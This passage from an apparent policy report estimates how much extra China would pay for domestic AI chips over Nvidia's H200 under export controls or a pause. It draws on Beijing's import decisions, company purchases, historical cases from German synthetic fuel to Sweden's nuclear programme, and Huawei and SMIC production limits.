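Beijing has also rejected chips that the United States was willing to sell. In 2025 it urged companies not to buy the H20, an Nvidia chip weakened to comply with US export controls. That September it ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel orders for another weakened chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*.

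Beijing gave up relatively little with these refusals, because Chinese companies, including Huawei, had products that rivalled the H20 (The Straits Times, *China gives green light to importing first batch of Nvidia's H200*, 2026). The H200 is a better test of what Beijing will give up, because it is about six times as powerful as the H20 and no Chinese chip matches it.

Washington agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and Beijing has since repeatedly changed course:

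- **January 2026:** Chinese customs first told agents that the H200 could not enter the country. Later that month the government approved several hundred thousand, and it discussed making importers buy a quota of domestic chips as well.
- **May:** The United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. They held back after guidance from Beijing, and Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026).
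- **July:** Officials told companies that they could buy limited quantities for training, with fewer than 200,000 approvals in all, and should put domestic processors first for running finished models.
- **August:** The first H200s arrived under case-by-case import licences. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.
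- **November:** About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved imports in bulk. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

The July and November figures come from AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which carries reporting by Reuters.

The Hong Kong stockpile has about two-thirds of the theoretical computing power of all the Ascends Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that those Ascends will match 880,000 H100s, and the H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, with more memory. At 40 per cent utilisation, about 81,000 H200s could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in 180 days, so the stockpile would be enough for seven such runs at once.

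A company with 10,000 H200s could finish a run the size of Kimi K3's in about 70 days, but one the size of Grok 4's would take four years. Beijing's rationing has so far left companies enough imported chips to train the kind of model China already makes, but not enough to match the largest known American runs unless several companies pooled their chips. If Beijing put frontier AI ahead of every other goal, it would have let the H200s in.

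### The premium these choices imply

Unofficial prices allow a rough estimate of what Beijing gives up by refusing an H200. AsiaOne reports that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-H200 server at the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. The earlier price works out at about $37,000 per chip, including a share of the server.

An H200 has about twice the peak FP8 speed of an Ascend 950DT. If each Ascend costs $20,000 plus $10,000 for server and networking equipment, two of them cost $60,000, so m is 1.6. If the H200 also runs at twice the utilisation in training, four Ascends match it, and m is 3.2. For jobs that depend on memory bandwidth, such as generating text, 1.2 Ascends match an H200, and m is about 1.

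| Policy | What it gives up or pays | Implied premium |
|---|---|---|
| Discouraging the H20 | A chip that Huawei could rival | About 1 |
| Domestic chips for generating text | H200s | About 1 |
| Domestic chips for training | H200s | 1.6–3.2 |
| Half-price electricity | About $900 per chip | Up to 1.05 |
| Equipment subsidy planned in 2022 | A fifth of the purchase price | Up to 1.25 |
| The Big Fund | Better returns elsewhere | No estimate |

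The training estimate is the most important and the least certain. The $37,000 price for the H200 is unofficial and dates from when the United States still barred H200 exports, and a lower legal price would raise m. Epoch AI assumed the Ascend's price. Huawei had hardly begun to ship the 950DT for training by late 2026, so a company that was refused an H200 often had no new Ascend to buy instead. A price ratio doesn't measure the resulting delay.

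Beijing does seem to consider the premium when it allocates chips. It reserves its limited H200 permits for training, where domestic chips are at their worst, and steers domestic chips towards running finished models, where they cost about the same. This division helps keep the extra cost down. The policy therefore implies that Beijing readily accepts a premium near 1, but accepts one of 2 or 3 only reluctantly and in part. It gives almost no evidence about a premium of 5, because no Chinese policy has yet made a leading laboratory pay one when it had a choice.

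### What companies buy when they can choose

Chinese companies still prefer Nvidia for their most demanding work. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account by four analysts of the Chinese AI industry's main conference, says that leading models still train largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which companies rent abroad. Zhipu (Z.ai) has trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Ascends, but Triolo expects Moonshot to keep its main training runs on Nvidia for as long as it can get thousands of Blackwell chips. DeepSeek reportedly returned to Nvidia after its training run on Ascends failed. Official encouragement was not enough to make it accept both the higher cost and the risk of failure.

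Triolo expects the first users of Huawei's largest system to be Huawei itself, state-backed cloud companies, telecom operators, other state-owned firms and laboratories that need an all-Chinese system. Independent laboratories would start with less demanding work and move their main training runs to the system only once it had proved reliable or relying on Nvidia had become too risky.

Many companies plan to spend more on domestic chips. Gao (2026), in *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia's advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers*, reports a Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 60 executives, who expected domestic products to take 46 per cent of their AI chip budgets over the next year, up from 30 per cent. But they worked at software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies, few of which train frontier models. In *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), TrendForce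 expects domestic chips to take nearly 90 per cent of China's high-end market in 2026. Most Nvidia chips are unavailable, so that share reflects a lack of alternatives more than companies' preferences.

By October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, worth over $35 billion, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. The RTX Pro 5500 is a workstation card, much weaker than an H200. The companies wanted it mainly for running finished models, which Beijing wants them to do on domestic chips. The orders exaggerate demand somewhat, since Nvidia told partners that they might receive only 5 to 10 per cent of what they asked for, which gave buyers a reason to order more than they needed.

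Some buyers may accept very high prices to avoid domestic chips, or because they can't get any. At 6 million yuan a server, each H200 costs about $110,000, nearly as much as four Ascends with their equipment. Sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan, or about $2.9 million, for a smuggled Blackwell server. If it holds eight chips, that is about seven times the roughly $400,000 that eight B300s would cost at Epoch AI's price plus $10,000 each for equipment. However, these asking prices come from a single source, and what a few desperate buyers pay for a few servers is a poor guide to what anyone would pay for 100,000 chips.

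### When the alternative disappears

The US rule of November 2026 on renting computing power abroad puts Chinese companies closer to the position of a holdout state, because it threatens their main way of using Nvidia's best chips. The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* reported the first reactions in December. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware to domestic suppliers, and Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar shifts. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, which Mint's *China's AI race* converts to $4.2 billion.

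If Tencent moved half of that, its $2.1 billion would buy as much computing as $1.4 billion spent on Nvidia chips at m = 1.5, or $700 million at m = 3. At m = 3, it would have to add $4.2 billion to get all the computing it had planned. It does not seem to be planning such an increase. A source told Reuters that Tencent's overall spending would fall in 2027, and three sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might lower its long-term target for data centres.

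Part of the reason is that Chinese factories can't make enough chips, so the companies could not spend the full amount. But companies also normally buy less computing when its price rises. The effects on training have come quickly. Z.ai has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot has warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year.

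### Who bears the cost

When Beijing limits chip imports, the burden falls on companies and their customers rather than on the government's budget. Tencent's shareholders pay for less powerful computing, Moonshot's engineers spend months adapting software, and customers wait longer for better models. Even the Big Fund's third phase gets only about a sixth of its money from the finance ministry, and much of the rest from banks and other state-owned investors. China as a whole may therefore be paying a considerable premium, though its government has shown only limited willingness to pay one itself.

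This arrangement works for ordinary computing because companies can pass on some of the cost or absorb it. It would work less well for a frontier run at m = 5, where the state would probably have to pay the difference. For the Grok 4-sized run, the difference is about $4.5 billion in chips, roughly half of what the finance ministry put into the third phase of the Big Fund.

DeepSeek may provide the first direct evidence of how much extra cost Beijing will accept, if the government pays for it to train its largest models on Ascends while H200s are available. Graylin reports that the company is now partly state-owned, has no conventional business model, and owes its valuation partly to the expectation that the state will underwrite it. DeepSeek has already tried to train on Ascends and abandoned the attempt.

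### Protecting an industry or buying frontier AI

All this suggests a simpler explanation, that Beijing is protecting a young industry rather than buying frontier AI at any price. Governments often shut out a better foreign product so that domestic companies can gain customers and experience. Protecting Chinese chipmakers would explain why Beijing discouraged the H20 once Huawei could compete with it, why it considered tying import permits to purchases of domestic chips, and why Chinese companies may use H200s more freely outside the mainland than inside it.

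This explanation has a weakness. SMIC's most advanced stable process was already running above 93 per cent of capacity in June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, so Huawei can probably sell every chip it can make. Letting in 600,000 H200s would take few orders from Huawei this year. Protection makes more sense as a way of changing software habits. A developer who can't get Nvidia chips has to learn to use Ascends instead of continuing to write code for CUDA, and the next developer benefits from that work.

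Security may be another reason to refuse H200s. The US government takes 25 per cent of H200 sales and, to collect this legally, requires the chips to pass through American territory. Engadget reports that Beijing worries about hidden vulnerabilities in the chips. That worry could explain keeping H200s out of government systems, but it is a weaker reason to keep them out of a private laboratory that already rents Nvidia chips abroad.

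Limiting imports makes sense mainly if Beijing cares more about building up the domestic industry than about training the largest possible models now. It might also fear that Washington will cut off Nvidia's chips sooner or later, and the November rule made that fear look justified. Beijing could then reasonably accept a few years of slower and more expensive computing to secure a domestic supply. But if that were its only motive, it would probably stockpile H200s as well, since the United States can't easily take back a chip already in a Chinese data centre.

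In a pause, the coalition would keep Nvidia's chips out of China, so Huawei would have the whole market even without import rules. Beijing could then spend on frontier training without weakening its own chipmakers. China's present restraint is therefore weak evidence that it would spend little as a holdout. Its record since 2014 is better evidence, and suggests that it would keep funding chip factories, but not that it would pay five times the price for a frontier model.

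## What states have paid for substitutes when the better product was denied

Chinese companies can still buy or rent some Nvidia chips, so their experience is a poor guide to what a state would do if it expected to lose the better product altogether. Older cases are closer. Germany and South Africa made motor fuel from coal because they feared losing imported oil. Iraq enriched uranium by a method that other countries had dropped as wasteful, and the Soviet Union copied American computers. These programmes show how much extra a state will pay for something that other countries get more cheaply, rather than how much it will spend on something new, as the Manhattan Project and Apollo do. Cost helped to end other efforts, including American synthetic fuel in the 1980s and Sweden's atomic bomb programme.

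### The price of German petrol

Germany had plenty of coal and very little oil. Of the 44 million barrels it used in 1938, about 28 million came from overseas, so an enemy navy could cut them off. *The role of synthetic fuel in World War II Germany* (Becker, 1981) traces the search for a substitute to the 1920s, when Germans remembered the British blockade of the First World War, were short of foreign currency, and heard rumours that the world's oil was about to run out.

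German chemists found two main ways to turn coal into liquid fuel. Hydrogenation forces hydrogen into coal at high temperature and pressure, and produces good petrol. The Fischer-Tropsch process breaks coal down into gas, then turns the gas into a liquid, mostly diesel. The chemical company IG Farben opened the first large hydrogenation plant in 1927, and hydrogenation later supplied most of Germany's synthetic fuel.

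*Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry* (Stranges, 1984) puts the cost of hydrogenation at 190 marks per ton of fuel, more than double the price of imported petrol, so the premium m was above 2. *Fueling the Third Reich* (Krammer, 1978) describes imports as "several times less expensive", which suggests 3 or more. Neither historian gives the import price used in the comparison, so this evidence can only place m roughly between two and four. The production cost is also uncertain. In a postwar report by BIOS, a British intelligence body, one interviewee put hydrogenation oil at 240 to 250 marks a ton and Fischer-Tropsch oil at 320, though he may have counted different costs.

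Early cost estimates were lower. At the pilot plant where Friedrich Bergius developed hydrogenation, processing a ton of coal cost 71 marks and yielded 490 to 650 kilograms of liquids worth 141 marks. That is 109 to 145 marks per ton of liquid, so the later figure of 190 marks was 1.3 to 1.7 times as high. Hydrogenation looked profitable in the 1920s but needed protection from imports in the 1930s.

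A comparison in marks may also overstate what the German government thought it was giving up. Imported petrol had to be paid for in foreign currency, which Germany lacked, while German miners and engineers could be paid in marks. If imported petrol cost 90 marks a ton at the official exchange rate, but the government valued foreign currency at twice that rate, the real cost of the import would be 180 marks, and the premium on synthetic petrol would almost disappear. In testimony from the postwar trial of IG Farben's leaders, reproduced in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VII*, a manager said the obvious reason for the state's order of 350,000 tons a year was to save foreign exchange. China has run large trade surpluses for decades, so it would get no such discount on domestic chips.

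### Who paid for it

German motorists paid much of the premium. The government kept imported petrol expensive with a duty, which rose from 77.40 to 129 marks a ton in April 1930, according to *Fischer-Tropsch Synthesis, Catalysts and Catalysis, Vol. 163*. Krammer reports that the duty on light petrol had reached 270.90 marks by December 1936. This was more than the entire cost of making synthetic petrol, so German fuel could have undercut foreign petrol even if the foreign petrol had been free before duty. According to another statement from the IG Farben trial, also in the Mazal Library, newspapers around 1932 were calling for lower duties, and some people blamed the synthetic plant at Leuna for the high price of petrol.

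The state also took over much of the producers' risk. In a contract of December 1933, it gave IG Farben a ten-year guarantee of price and sales volume for what GHDI, a collection of German historical documents, calls "otherwise uncompetitive" fuel, and IG Farben had to hand back substantial excess profits. But in 1934 the Ministry of Economics forced the main brown-coal producers to form a joint company, Brabag, and pay for new synthetic fuel plants.

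The German treasury contributed little. Ten hydrogenation plants under the Four-Year Plan of 1936 were to cost 1,150 million marks. Krammer lists the sources of 574 million marks that the plan required industry to raise. Almost all of it came from bonds, new shares, bank loans and the companies' own funds, while government credits supplied 12 million, or 2 per cent. As in China today, the government could give orders to companies, so it did not have to pay the extra cost from its own budget.

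For the country as a whole, the burden was modest. Germany's national income in the later 1930s was roughly 70 billion marks a year, so the ten plants cost about 1.6 per cent of one year's income, or 0.4 per cent a year over four years. Making the fuel cost extra too. When war broke out, Germany could make 1.47 million tons of synthetic fuel a year. If each ton cost 95 to 140 marks more than an imported one, the premium came to between 140 million and 205 million marks a year, or 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of national income. (The two sums overlap if the 190 marks includes wear on the plants.)

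Germany paid at most about 0.7 per cent of its national income a year for its fuel. For China, the premium on a one-gigawatt cluster at m = 5 would be a one-time $128 billion, or 0.65 per cent of GDP. Germany's example suggests that a determined state would pay that. But the premium on a leading laboratory's compute would be about 1 per cent of GDP every year, which is more than Germany paid.

### What limited the programme

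Germany started its synthetic fuel programme despite the price, but soon ran short of steel and workers. The plan of October 1936 called for 36 million barrels of fuel a year by October 1938. In 1938 Germany produced about 10 million barrels of synthetic fuel and 4 million of crude. Synthetic output did not reach 36 million barrels until 1943. By then Hermann Göring, who ran the Four-Year Plan, had asked for 88 million, and his officials had cut that to 68 million for lack of steel. Only nine of the twelve Fischer-Tropsch plants due in April 1938 were working by 1945.

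The programme did fairly well against its revised target. Krammer finds that a revised 1938 plan lowered the fuel target for 1940 by 15 per cent, and that output fell only about 5 per cent short of the new target. Production still nearly doubled between 1936 and 1939.

Steel was scarce, so every ton used in a fuel plant was unavailable for tanks. When Albert Speer became armaments minister in February 1942, he cut back construction of the hydrogenation plants because they would take years to finish and the army needed weapons at once. German leaders tried to speed up the work again in late 1943, but it was too late to help. A state might be willing to pay any premium for a substitute and still stop expanding production when the substitute competes for resources with something it needs sooner.

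Germany also got by on less fuel. At the start of the war civilians used about 200,000 tons of petrol a month. The government cut this to 71,000 tons by the spring of 1940 and to less than 24,000 in 1944, 88 per cent below the initial level. Owners converted tens of thousands of vehicles to run on gas from burning wood or peat. The cost of a ton of synthetic petrol does not include the burden of these measures, which also resulted from losing oil.

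That price also excludes the value of forced labour. Krammer counts 34,000 slave labourers in the fuel industry by September 1944, at least 30 per cent of its workforce. German production costs from the war years are therefore a poor guide to what the same fuel would have cost a government that paid its workers.

### Whether the substitute worked

The German armed forces depended on synthetic fuel for most of the war. It rose from 22 per cent of the country's oil supply in 1938 to more than half in 1943, and Stranges says it provided most of the military's fuel. Toprani (2019), in *Oil and the Great Powers*, calls it strategically irreplaceable because it was the only reliable wartime source if Germany lost its overseas imports.

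Germany still had far less oil than its opponents. In 1939 it could count on about 3.8 million tons a year from all sources, including Austria, while the United States produced 164 million. A German army study cited by Becker found in May 1941, the month before Germany invaded the Soviet Union, that supply was 26 per cent below military needs and that stocks would be gone by August.

Historians dispute how far oil explains the invasion. *Oil and Grand Strategy* (Toprani, 2012) treats the fuel crisis after the fall of France as one of several causes, along with Nazi ideology and the lack of other options. *Roundtable XXI-48* (Dietrich, Brew and colleagues, 2020) reviews a later book in which Toprani argues that German leaders saw synthetic fuel mainly as a stopgap until they could conquer real oilfields. One of the reviewers, Alfred Mierzejewski, objects that racist ideology drove Hitler's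 decisions and that Germany's internal oil studies explain little. If Toprani is right, the German government paid the premium for synthetic fuel while planning to seize real oilfields, so its spending did not mean that it had accepted the substitute.

The German fuel was also worse in aircraft, where quality mattered most. By 1939 British and American air forces had begun to use 100-octane petrol, which allows a more powerful engine. Becker says this made aircraft 15 per cent faster and that the German air force never had fuel as good. The German method of making such fuel was more complicated and expensive. Stranges describes some German output as 100-octane petrol, but the best German aviation grade Krammer lists was rated at 95.

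Allied bombing from May 1944 ended the programme's usefulness. According to Speer, attacks in May and June cut the output of aviation fuel by 90 per cent. Postwar estimates put the loss of productive capacity at only 13 per cent, so Krammer blames most of the shortage on the collapse of transport. The figures are compatible, because a plant can lose months of output to raids and repairs without losing much of its equipment. The substitute had concentrated Germany's fuel supply in a few large plants that the Allies could find.

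### When oil was for sale again

After the war Germany no longer faced a blockade, and it lost interest in making petrol from coal. The Allies' 1945 ban on the process does not explain this, because West Germany was free to resume from 1951, and by then its companies had adapted the plants to refine imported crude. Becker writes that by 1964 the plants were no longer competitive even as crude refineries.

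Other countries also gave the process up. In 1935 the British company Imperial Chemical Industries built a coal hydrogenation plant at Billingham, in north-east England. The plant made 100,000 tons of petrol a year and supplied the Royal Air Force during the war, but the company ended the programme in 1958 for economic reasons. The US government tried the process at a plant in Louisiana, Missouri. An anonymous article on Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, says the plant's petrol cost about 25 per cent more than ordinary petrol and that the Eisenhower administration closed the plant in 1953 under pressure from the oil industry. If that figure is right, the United States refused to pay 1.25 times the ordinary cost when oil was plentiful, though Germany had accepted 2 times or more when it expected a blockade.

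The oil crises of the 1970s revived interest in synthetic fuel. In 1980 Congress approved $20 billion for it, the first part of a planned $88 billion. The $20 billion equalled about 0.7 per cent of US GDP that year. Becker thought the full $88 billion reasonable because the country was spending about $90 billion a year on imported oil. He believed the only real obstacle was a lack of political will. West Germany planned 14 large coal plants of its own.

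Most of those plants never opened, and the US Synthetic Fuels Corporation closed once oil was cheap again. Crude had cost more than $35 a barrel at the start of the 1980s and briefly fell below $15 in 1986. A synthetic fuel that cost the equivalent of $60 a barrel would have gone from about 1.7 times the price of crude to about 4 times. The fall in price also suggested that the country could get all the oil it wanted, so the programme had lost much of its purpose as well as its economic case.

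### South Africa under the oil embargo

South Africa kept making fuel from coal through the same fall in prices. It had founded a state company, Sasol, in 1950, which opened its first plant in 1955. Apartheid, the government's policy of racial segregation, increasingly isolated the country. Arab oil producers stopped selling to it in 1973, and Iran, which had become its main supplier, stopped after its 1979 revolution. South Africa responded by building two much larger Fischer-Tropsch plants, the first of which began operating in 1980. According to Becker, South Africa had decided not to depend on unfriendly oil-producing states.

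The two new plants cost roughly 6 billion rand, about a tenth of South Africa's GDP in 1980. Spread over most of a decade, this was probably more than 1 per cent of GDP a year, a heavier burden than Germany's ten plants. Becker expected the three plants to supply half the country's fuel by 1985, but later estimates of their actual share are usually lower, around a third.

South Africa bought the rest of its oil, much of it secretly. Kelanic (2020), in *Black Gold and Blackmail*, points out that the global market makes oil sanctions very hard to enforce, and traders were willing to break this embargo for a higher price. President P. W. Botha said in 1986 that the country had paid 22 billion rand more than normal for oil between 1973 and 1984. By his figure, this extra cost was well over three times the cost of building the two plants. A holdout state would probably also pay for both substitute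 chips and smuggled supplies of the better ones, although chips have far fewer makers than oil has producers.

The premium South Africa paid for fuel made from coal is harder to estimate because the oil price changed so much. By about 1989 the government was guaranteeing Sasol a price equivalent to roughly $23 a barrel of crude, when the world price was about $18. That is about 1.3 times the world price, but it applied to existing plants, and a new plant would have needed a higher price to cover its construction.

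This also weakens the contrast with the United States. By 1986 South Africa had finished its plants, while most of the American projects were still proposals. A finished plant is worth running if fuel sales cover coal and wages, even if they never recover the construction cost. A state that had already bought a cluster of older chips would be in a similar position, since the chips cost far more to buy than to run.

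Sasol's plants achieved much of what the government wanted. They made an embargo less dangerous, although South Africa still needed imported oil. The plants outlasted the embargo and apartheid. South Africa still makes fuel from coal, and Sasol became a large private company.

### Iraq and the Soviet Union

Iraq's nuclear programme shows how an extreme premium can mislead outsiders. Israel destroyed Iraq's French-built reactor in 1981, and foreign suppliers would not sell the country modern enrichment equipment. Iraq turned to an enrichment method that the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned because it consumed so much electricity. Rough estimates of the whole secret programme's cost run as high as $10 billion, but they cover much more than this method.

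Iraq went ahead despite the cost, but it had not made enough material for a bomb when the Gulf War interrupted the programme in 1991. Inspectors were surprised by what they found after the war, partly because foreign experts had assumed that nobody would still choose such an inefficient method. There is no reliable figure for the premium Iraq paid, because it could not buy the better equipment openly at any price. Still, the case shows that a government may pursue a project even when it is a poor use of money.

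Western export controls restricted sales of advanced computers to the Soviet bloc. The Soviet government built a substitute, but too late to catch up. At the end of the 1960s it decided to build machines compatible with IBM's System/360, which had come out in 1964, and enlisted its eastern European allies to help. The first models reached users in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation.

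Copying gave Soviet users access to a large amount of Western software but tied them to designs that were several years old, because each copy could start only after the original had appeared. Soviet prices do not give a meaningful cost ratio, because planners set them and they did not reflect scarcity. The clearest loss was time. The Soviet Union kept funding its computer industry into the 1980s, but the gap with the West widened.

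### Sweden's bomb

Sweden's case differs because no country would have sold it a nuclear weapon, so it had to make its own or go without. Swedish scientists began studying the bomb in 1945, and in the 1950s the head of the armed forces openly wanted one. The country had uranium, reactors and a capable arms industry, so it could probably have built one.

Money was one reason Sweden did not build the bomb. It would have competed with aircraft and other conventional weapons for the same defence budget, and by the 1960s the armed forces had become less enthusiastic. The ruling Social Democrats were divided over it, and many Swedes opposed it on moral grounds. Swedish planners increasingly assumed that the United States would intervene if the Soviet Union attacked. The United States was also offering cheap reactor fuel on the condition that buyers used it peacefully, which made an independent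 nuclear industry less attractive. Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

It is hard to say how much cost alone influenced Sweden's decision. Sweden might have found the money if it had felt as vulnerable as Israel did. But a rich and technically advanced state still weighed the cost of a supposedly decisive weapon against its other spending.

### Price, availability and need

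| Case | Premium | National burden | Did cost stop it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, fuel from coal, to 1945 | Above 2, perhaps 4 | Up to 0.7% of national income a year | No, but steel and labour limited it | Supplied most military fuel until 1944 |
| South Africa, fuel from coal | About 1.3 for existing plants in 1989 | Two plants cost about a tenth of one year's GDP | No | Reduced dependence on imports |
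| Iraq, uranium enrichment | Unknown | Up to $10 billion for the whole programme | No | No bomb before the 1991 war |
| Soviet Union, computers | No meaningful figure | Unknown | No | Working machines, years behind |
| Britain, petrol from coal | Unknown | One plant | Yes, in 1958 | Supplied the air force in wartime |
| United States, synthetic fuel, 1980s | Rose as oil became cheaper | First $20 billion equalled 0.7% of GDP | Partly | Closed in 1986 |
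| Sweden, nuclear weapons | No original for sale | Competed with conventional arms | Partly | Never built |

Price explains little of the pattern. The American plant in Missouri closed at a premium of perhaps 1.25, while Germany built more plants at a premium above 2. Differences in technology don't explain it either, because Germany, Britain and the United States all used forms of the same process.

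Whether a state kept making a substitute depended largely on whether it could count on buying the better product. Germany made petrol from coal when it expected a blockade and stopped when it could safely import oil. Britain kept its own coal-to-petrol plant through the war and closed it in peacetime. The United States dropped its programme when cheap oil returned, while South Africa, which still faced an embargo, continued.

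When nobody would sell, perceived need seems to have determined whether a state kept trying to build its own. Neither Sweden nor Iraq could buy a nuclear bomb or the best equipment for making one, yet Iraq continued its weapons program and Sweden ended its own. Sweden felt increasingly safe without the weapon, and its government had to answer to voters and to its own armed forces. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had just fought a long war with Iran and faced no such opposition at home. Because the two countries differed in both perceived need and type of government, it is hard to separate the effects of each.

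A state's response also depends on how much it needs the product. Kelanic contrasts Germany in the early Nazi period, which relied on fairly subdued measures such as saving oil and making alliances with producers, with Japan in 1941, which went to war to seize oil territory before the Allies could cut it off. A very determined state may therefore choose not to pay for a substitute because it thinks it can take the original. A state short of chips might smuggle them, steal designs or pressure a country that makes chips.

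On this evidence, a state would be most willing to pay extra for inferior chips during a pause, when it could not expect to buy better ones for years. It would still have to believe that it needed a frontier model. A pause might weaken that belief, because the state's rivals would have stopped training larger models, or strengthen it, if the state saw a chance to get ahead.

### How far the comparison carries

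Germany is the only case here with a reasonably well-documented premium in the two- to fivefold range, and the top of that range depends on one historian's phrase about imports. South Africa's figure is much lower, and the Iraqi and Soviet premiums are unknown. States have therefore paid premiums of this kind before, but the evidence comes mainly from one regime that was preparing for a war of conquest. None of these cases shows a state knowingly paying five times the price for a substitute it could measure and compare with the better product.

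Survivorship bias affects these cases too, because historians rarely study governments that considered a substitute, found it too expensive and did nothing. Sweden left a record because its programme was large and public. Other governments probably rejected substitutes with less publicity, and counting those decisions would make cost look more important.

Some of the evidence comes from people who wanted to revive the technology. Krammer worked on a project that re-examined German methods for possible use after the 1973 oil embargo, and Becker argued in 1981 that the United States should follow Germany's example. Their production figures come largely from wartime and postwar records and are probably sound. Becker's optimism about the costs is less reliable, since the American programme he praised as a cautious first step closed within five years.

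High premiums are easier to accept in wartime, and fuel is unusually important in war. A tank is useless without petrol, so the last barrel may be worth almost as much as the tank. Fuel was also a small part of Germany's military spending, so even doubling its price added little to the total. A frontier model has no such obvious role in a state's defences. Its value depends on uses that are still uncertain, and compute makes up half or more of its cost, so a high premium on compute makes the whole project much more expensive.

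Fuel can also be useful in any quantity. Half the planned petrol moves half the trucks, and Germany benefited from its first plant long before it finished the others. With half the chips planned for a training run, a state would have to train a smaller model or take much longer. A smaller model could still be very useful, as Kimi K3 suggests, but a state that wanted the abilities of the largest models might gain little from a partial effort.

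The most important difference is probably how quickly the product loses value. Apart from high-grade aviation petrol, German fuel did the same job as imported fuel, and a barrel produced in 1943 was as useful as one from 1938. A computer is worth less when everyone else has a better one, as the Soviet Union found. AI models lose value even faster, so the Soviet case is the better guide to an open race, where a state could pay a threefold premium and still end up with a model that its rivals had surpassed. In a pause, a late model would keep much more of its value, and the state's position would be closer to Germany's.

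## Limits of chip supply that money cannot quickly lift

A state can pay a premium only for chips that someone can make, and for several years extra money may add very few. Germany was willing to pay for synthetic petrol but fell years behind its targets, partly because it lacked steel. China may be similarly held back by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Suppose a factory can make 320,000 training chips a year and has already sold them all. If the government offers twice the price, the factory still makes 320,000. The government can take chips that a company had ordered, or buyers can bid up the price, but the country gets no extra computing.

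Mint's *Chinas AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* reports that by September 2026 Huawei had raised the indicated price of an Ascend 950DT card to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), 20 to 50 per cent above its quotes two months earlier. High-bandwidth memory was scarce, and Chinese chipmakers were paying grey-market sellers several times the normal price for it. A training run the size of Grok 4's needs about 280,000 of these cards for 180 days, so the price increase alone would add $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion to the cost.

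The new price is also well above the $20,000 Epoch AI assumed. If an Nvidia B300 still costs $40,000, the training premium rises from 4–5 to about 7–9, and the chips for the run cost about $10 billion instead of $5.7 billion. China could still afford that, but a premium of two to five depends on a price Huawei was no longer quoting.

Some of the higher price passes from one Chinese company to another, so the country does not lose that money. When one project takes scarce chips, the country's real loss is whatever other users would have done with them.

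### How many chips Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Their combined theoretical power equals 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. Even at the extremes of its uncertainty range, Huawei's share reaches only 6 per cent. Epoch AI built the estimate from the memory available for each type of chip, and the chips' peak speeds give the last column:

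| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

The 950PR's slow memory makes it a poor choice for training. That leaves about 750,000 chips suited to a large run, half of the total.

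Other estimates vary widely. The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a September 2025 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), put that year's Ascend shipments at 805,000. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations (McGuire, 2025), assumes 1 million chips for 2026 in a median case and 2 million in an aggressive one. Epoch AI's estimate is midway between the two. In the aggressive case, production doubles again in 2027, but Huawei's output still falls to 2 per cent of Nvidia's because Nvidia's chips improve faster.

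For a holdout in a pause, the number of chips matters more than Huawei's share.

### Lithography, wafers and yield

SMIC can't buy EUV machines, but Chinese factories have imported many of the older DUV ones. Patel and colleagues say China could still buy ASML's NXT:1980, a DUV machine that can make 7 nm chips. Japan and the Netherlands often matched American rules months late or not at all, so Chinese firms also ordered years' worth of equipment whenever they saw new controls coming.

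With these machines, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, which they called a conservative estimate. That capacity is far more than Ascend production requires. A standard wafer has room for about 140 dies the size of those in the Ascend 950. At the 35 per cent yield that follows from Epoch AI's assumption about defects, about 50 would work, enough for 25 chips at two dies each. The 280,000 chips for the Grok 4-sized run would therefore take about 11,000 wafers, or roughly a week of SMIC's output at 45,000 a month. If only one die in ten worked, the chips would still take less than a month of output.

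*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) argues that this capacity is a more immediate limit on Chinese efforts to replace Nvidia than chip design. SMIC's factories ran at 97.3 per cent of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*, although that figure also covers its many older production lines. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company has been raising prices during the shortage.

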